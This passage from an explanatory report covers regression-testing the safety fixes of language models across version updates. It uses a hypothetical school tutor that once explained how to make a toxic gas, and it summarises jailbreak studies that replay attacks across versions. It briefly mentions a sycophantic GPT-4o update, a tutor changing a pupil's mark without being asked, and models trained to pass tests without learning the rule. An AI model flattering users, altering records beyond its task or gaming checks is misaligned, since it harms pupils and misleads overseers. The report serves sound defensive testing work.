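Shen and colleagues likewise found no consistent improvement over time, and some Qwen3 models did worse than the older Qwen2.5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

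### A weaker model and a returned fault

These studies show that a newer model can be less safe than an older one, but they do not directly show that a repaired fault came back. To show that, researchers would need a known fault, evidence that a fix had stopped it, and a test showing that the same requests succeed again after a later change. Mitra's search develops new attacks for each model, and Li and colleagues compare versions without knowing what the developer repaired between them. Ford and colleagues reuse the same prompts, but they report overall rates, and nobody had repaired the models' answers to those prompts.

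A new model can lose a specific fix even if it fails less often overall. Suppose a firm has 1,000 dangerous test requests, five of which concern a toxic gas. The old model fails on 200 requests but on none of those five. The new model fails on 100, including all five. The overall failure rate has halved, but the fault that the firm worked hardest to remove has returned.

The closest evidence of a fixed problem returning comes from computer code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 380,800 short programs written by 32 models from seven families worked and resisted an attack. In every family, the newest models wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. But eval injection, a weakness that lets an attacker's input run as part of the program, returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro after Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated it.

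In another case, the cause seems to have been the newer models' greater ability. When asked to write a search function, earlier models produced a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's input as a regular expression, a more powerful kind of search pattern. This makes the function more useful but less secure, because an attacker can write a pattern that takes so long to process that it exhausts the computer's resources.

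This example concerns insecure code rather than misconduct, and Santos de Moura and colleagues do not show that Google deliberately trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to avoid eval injection. The improvement may have been a side effect, which a later change could easily undo. Still, application providers should worry about this pattern, in which a weakness disappears in one version and reappears in the next while the overall results improve.

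This would be easier to manage if companies could predict which old cases will fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible predictors on six benchmarks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. An update could raise the average score even though the new model failed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor of these failures for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to an answer worked better. Combining the measures rarely improved the predictions.

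That study concerns correct answers, not safety, but there is little reason to expect dangerous answers to be easier to predict. Even if a new model scores better on average or gives confident answers, the tutor firm cannot assume it is safe to skip retesting its old toxic-gas requests.

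## Testing that a fix survives the next release

The tutor firm needs a regression test for its old toxic-gas requests, meaning a check for a known fault that it keeps and reruns at each change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests as a defence against people who tamper with a model by fine-tuning it, but the tests are just as necessary for ordinary updates.

### From a closed incident to a permanent test

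The firm should write the test before it closes the incident, while it still has the logs and the staff remember what happened. The table applies the steps to the toxic-gas answer, with invented numbers.

| Step | Entry for the toxic-gas incident |
|---|---|
| Record the required behaviour | The tutor never explains how to make the gas. It says which products not to mix and still answers questions about warning symbols. |
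| Save the case | The request, earlier messages, application prompt, tool results, settings and model version, without the pupil's name |
| Write variants | 1,000 dangerous requests with other excuses and wording, and 200 harmless look-alikes |
| Hold some back | 500 of the dangerous requests stay out of all training and away from the people who write fixes |
| Name an owner | Whoever is in charge of the chemistry feature, and a deputy |
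| Set a pass limit | At most one dangerous answer in 475 trials, and at most 20 of the 200 look-alikes blocked |
| Rerun | At every change of model, application prompt, tool or filter |
| Retire | Only with a written reason, a date and the owner's name |

The firm should first run the test on the faulty setup, which gave the dangerous answer 24% of the time in the replay. If the test passes there, it isn't detecting the fault and won't detect it in later releases.

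Developers also need to define failure carefully. Mitra at first counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack on Google's Gemma models, then revised the study to count only harmful replies. The first method had inflated the success rate of attacks by a factor of two to three, and that of old attacks replayed on other versions by a factor of six to sixteen. If the tutor replies "never mix these two, because they release a toxic gas", that is the right answer even though it is not a refusal. A test that counted it as a failure would push the firm towards a less helpful tutor.

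It would be reasonable to retire a test if the firm had stopped teaching chemistry or if another test covered the same requests. A year of clean results is a poor reason to retire one, since the fix may be what keeps the results clean.

### Testing the model, the filters and the application separately

A strong filter can hide a weakened model, as the layered-failure calculation showed, so a test of the finished tutor is not enough. Each part needs its own test:

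- For the model, the tester sends the dangerous requests with no filters running and counts harmful replies.
- For a filter, the tester feeds it saved requests and harmful replies directly, without calling the model. The set should include any new harmful replies from the latest model, because the filter may miss those more often.
- For the full application, the tester uses an ordinary pupil's account and checks what appears on the screen.

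If the application has tools, the last test should also check what they did. To test for the fault that raised a pupil's mark from 58 to 85, the firm can run the tutor on a copy of the school records and then check that the mark in the copy is still 58, since the tutor's reply would not prove that.

Protecting one part of an application may not protect another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access rules for a document store can't protect a secret in the system prompt.

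The firm can't run the first test itself on a hosted model because it can't switch off the host's filters, so the developer has to run it and share the result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, but application providers have no such right.

### Adding new attacks to the old cases

Rerunning old cases shows whether a known fault has returned, but the replayed Gemma attacks suggest that it finds few new faults. Fixed tests can still warn of a decline, though they understate how much a determined attacker could achieve. In Mitra's study, the 400 original requests, which were the same for every model, also succeeded most often on Gemma 3. This contradicts Mitra's conclusion that fixed tests would have missed that model's decline entirely.

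Each of Mitra's searches took about four hours of computing, and each replay took about eight minutes. A firm could therefore replay its old cases at every change and search for new ones when it moves to a new model or gives the model new abilities, such as reading images. It could then add any successful attack to the old cases.

### What a clean result proves

If the tutor passes every trial, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of dangerous requests. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

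(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a 1% fault produces no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

A 200-trial test has about a 13% chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of answers. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because if 10,000 pupils made such a request, about 100 would get the dangerous answer.

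A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good releases. A tutor with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail a 300-trial test about 26% of the time. If the firm instead runs about 475 trials and allows one failure, the test supports the same 1% bound, and the same tutor would pass about 92% of the time. The firm has to choose the rule before it sees any results, as with any test of a fix.

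The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the requests the firm cares about. Sending one request 300 times shows how the model handles that request but gives little information about others, so the firm should use many different wordings. The firm also cannot rely on being able to make the model's answers repeatable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting, which controlled how much answers varied.

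Running many tests also produces false alarms. Suppose the firm checks 500 behaviours, none of which has changed, and flags any difference so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. It will get about 25 false alarms. Repeating the flagged tests with fresh trials would leave about one, but it would also miss more real declines. If each round catches 80% of them, the two rounds together catch only 64%. The firm could accept that loss for algebra mistakes, but for the toxic gas it should investigate the first alarm.

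### One release across two companies

Suppose the developer also hosts the model and, in 60 days, will retire the version that the tutor uses. Under the duty table, whoever changes a part must retest it, and the application provider must then test the finished product. The schedule below is an original example.

| Day | Developer | Tutor firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announces the retirement, opens the new version for testing and lists what has changed, including filters | Records how the old version does on every test |
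| 1–7 | Shares its own test results without filters | Runs its private tests on the full application |
| 8–14 | Tries to reproduce any failures and warns other customers if necessary | Changes its prompt or filter and reruns all the tests |
| 15–21 | Watches for new patterns across customers | Moves 5% of pupils to the new version |
| 22–35 | Keeps the old version running | Moves 25%, then 50% |
| 36–59 | Keeps the old version running | Moves everyone, ready to return to the old version |
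| 60 | Retires the old version | Relies on its fallback model from now on |

The firm needs the old version's results because it can't test that version after day 60. If the firm finds a fault in month four, those results may be the only way to tell whether the old version had it too.

Before testing, the firm should tell the host to expect hundreds of dangerous requests, and it should send them under a separate identifier. Otherwise, the host's monitoring might treat the tests as misuse and suspend the tutor.

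In the first week, the new version gives 11 dangerous answers in 475 trials, ten more than the limit allows. Most of the requests ask for safety advice. The firm sends the developer three of the failing requests, with the number of attempts and failures, and keeps the rest private. The developer gets the same answers without the tutor's prompt, so it warns its other customers. The firm's staff, who have seen only those three requests, rewrite the prompt and retrain the filter. On the second run, the tutor gives no dangerous answers and blocks 12 of the 200 look-alikes, so it passes.

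OpenAI's migration guidance advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This is a sensible way to check quality, but it is likely to miss rare dangers. If 20 of the tutor's 100,000 weekly requests are dangerous, a representative sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

Partial rollout has the same limitation. If 20 pupils make dangerous requests in a week and 1,000 ask harmless questions that resemble them, a first stage covering 5% of pupils would include about one dangerous request and 50 harmless questions. That stage can't show that the gas answer is fixed, but it can show that the tutor has become too cautious. If 5% of these harmless questions are normally blocked, the firm could stop the rollout when the tutor blocks seven or more of the 50. A tutor that still blocked 5% would trigger this rule about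 1% of the time, while one that had begun blocking 20% would trigger it about 90% of the time.

The firm should write down its stop conditions before the first pupil is moved:

- one confirmed answer that explains how to make the gas;
- seven or more harmless look-alikes blocked in the first week;
- any change to school records that no teacher requested;
- twice the usual rate of complaints.

Whoever is on duty may stop the rollout under any of these conditions without asking a manager. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, gives a similar safeguard as an example, in which developers widen access gradually as monitoring results come in.

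Rollback means returning to the earlier setup. The firm should save the model version, prompt, filter settings and tool permissions as one bundle and restore them together, because it may never have tested the old model with the new prompt. It should also practise the rollback before day 15. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a rollback among the weaknesses of deployed systems.

A rollback doesn't undo changes the software has already made, so staff would have to correct any altered marks by hand. It also doesn't help if the developer is retiring the old version because of a serious flaw. In that case, the firm should turn off the affected subject until the new version passes.

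### How long a pinned version lasts

This schedule works only if the old model stays the same until the firm is ready to leave it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says each model ID, the name an application uses to request a model, refers to a pinned version whose underlying model does not change. This guarantee does not cover the aliases Anthropic accepts for some earlier models, which are names it can point to a different version. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said its aliases usually moved to a new version within a week of its release. A firm that used one could have switched models without changing its own software.

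Retirement notices can also confuse customers about aliases. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether OpenAI was retiring only the dated version of GPT-5 mini or also the general name. OpenAI's list of retirements now includes both.

Developers give very different amounts of notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an undated earlier policy, promised six months and guaranteed that each model would stay available for at least a year after launch. Anthropic still lists an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, at least a year after release, but it calls these dates tentative. Microsoft's *model retirements* warns that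 Microsoft retires some Azure models without first closing them to new customers.

| Company | Minimum notice | Fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants and image generation models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Retire with the original model |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Not covered in the policy |
| Microsoft, on Azure | No single period; dates listed for each model | Follow a separate schedule |

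The actual notice can differ from what a customer expects. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although both seem to be generally available models, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, exactly 60 days later. For a school product, part of that time falls in the Christmas holidays, when few pupils are there to try a partial rollout.

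A platform that hosts a model can retire it before the developer does. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on its own service on 15 June 2026, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the model's removal from Snowflake for 1 May. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service also set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic tells cloud customers not to rely on it to email them about retirements.

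Application providers may also need to pass notices on to their own customers. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make told customers of its automation platform which of their workflows would stop working and which models to use instead. The tutor firm may likewise have to warn schools if a change will affect their lessons.

A provider can retire the tools for making or testing a fix as well as the model. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI plans to stop letting existing self-serve customers start new fine-tuning jobs. If the tutor firm had fixed a fault by fine-tuning an OpenAI model, it could not then use that service to repeat the fix on a later model. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted testing tool, Evals, for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A firm should keep its test cases and past results in files it controls, so that it does not lose them when a provider shuts down a tool.

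A hosting provider can retire its copy of an open-weight model, but downloaded weights have no retirement date. Snowflake also scheduled two of OpenAI's open-weight models for removal on 1 May. A customer could keep using them by running the weights itself, but would then have to rerun its tests whenever it changed the server software.

### Filters around a pinned version

Pinning a model version doesn't necessarily keep the filters unchanged. Anthropic's guarantee covers the underlying model, and neither its retirement policy nor OpenAI's mentions filters, so customers have no clear promise that a host will warn them before changing a filter.

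After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, a new filter would have changed the answers a customer received from the model, even if the customer had pinned it and the model ID stayed the same. Anthropic announced that change, so the case doesn't show that hosts change filters secretly. The published policies don't settle whether they do.

Hosts have good reason not to promise long notice, since they may need to tighten a filter within minutes during an incident. A fairer contract would require same-day notice of urgent changes and advance notice of routine ones. The tutor firm can also run a small set of dangerous requests and harmless look-alikes every night. The firm should ask the host what happened if the share of blocked requests jumps when the firm has changed nothing.

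### What the Code of Practice requires after an update

For the most capable models, developers that sign the Code of Practice must reassess some changes before releasing them. The Code requires a report for each model explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples of what could undermine it include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident and a near miss.

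If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before the changed model goes on the market. It can reuse earlier assessments that still apply. The updated report must include a version number and a log of what changed and why. The developer must normally give the AI Office access to the report within five business days of approving it internally.

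Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the last exemption with a developer that shows Claude Opus to be safe and applies similar safeguards to Claude Sonnet.

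Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose and justify themselves. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests testing at each doubling of effective computing power, at the end of each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or more staff get access to it. The framework is a template based mainly on the Code and does not describe any developer's practice. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to an acceptable level.

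The Code covers weakened filters less directly. A developer must review its whole safety framework if its safeguards have become materially less effective, or are likely to, in a way that seriously undermines the framework. Removing a filter that the model's report relied on would probably also require a new report. But the developer decides what is material and can misjudge it, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

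These rules would not protect the tutor's fix in most cases, so the tutor firm has to keep its own test. The rules concern large-scale dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and mass manipulation. A developer could follow them fully and still release a model that tells a thirteen-year-old how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products. The updated report also goes to the AI Office, not to the developer's customers, and the Code requires a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

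### Cost, secrecy and training to the test

A small firm may not be able to afford all these tests. If one trial costs two cents, including an automatic check of the answer, 475 trials cost $9.50. Running 500 such tests costs $4,750, and a firm that edits its prompt every week would spend almost $250,000 a year. It could instead run the 20 most serious tests in full and give the other 480 only 50 trials each, for $670 per change. A fault that occurs 1% of the time is more likely to be missed than caught in 50 trials, so this suits only faults that do little harm. Someone also has to read the failures, which can cost more than the computing. Firms that make similar products could reduce the cost by sharing some of their tests.

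Keeping the held-back requests secret is harder. They are useful because the developer hasn't seen them, but the host can read every request the firm sends to a hosted model. If the host is also the developer, only the contract protects the test's privacy. The Code of Practice tells developers not to train on independent evaluators' tests without permission. The tutor firm is not an independent evaluator, so it should ask for the same promise in its contract.

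Developers also have information to keep secret, because publishing a list of requests that break a model would help attackers. They can still tell customers how many cases they tested on each subject, how many failed and whether filters were running. Customers can't verify those figures but can compare them with their own results.

A developer may also train a model on the test requests until it passes them without making it safer in general. But the developer should still have some examples of the fault to train on, because the next model may lose the fix without them. The firm therefore split its 1,000 dangerous requests in half, so that it can give one half to the developer for training and keep the other for testing. If the new model fails on none of the 500 training requests but on 12% of the 500 test requests, it has probably learned the examples better than the rule behind them.

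Held-back requests become a weaker test the more a firm uses them, even if nobody trains on them. A firm that tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those requests. The firm should record each use, move any request it has shared into the training half, and regularly replace some of the rest, ideally with new attacks and requests drawn from pupils' complaints. The request that caused the incident should stay in the test permanently, because the firm still needs to know whether it causes the same failure again.
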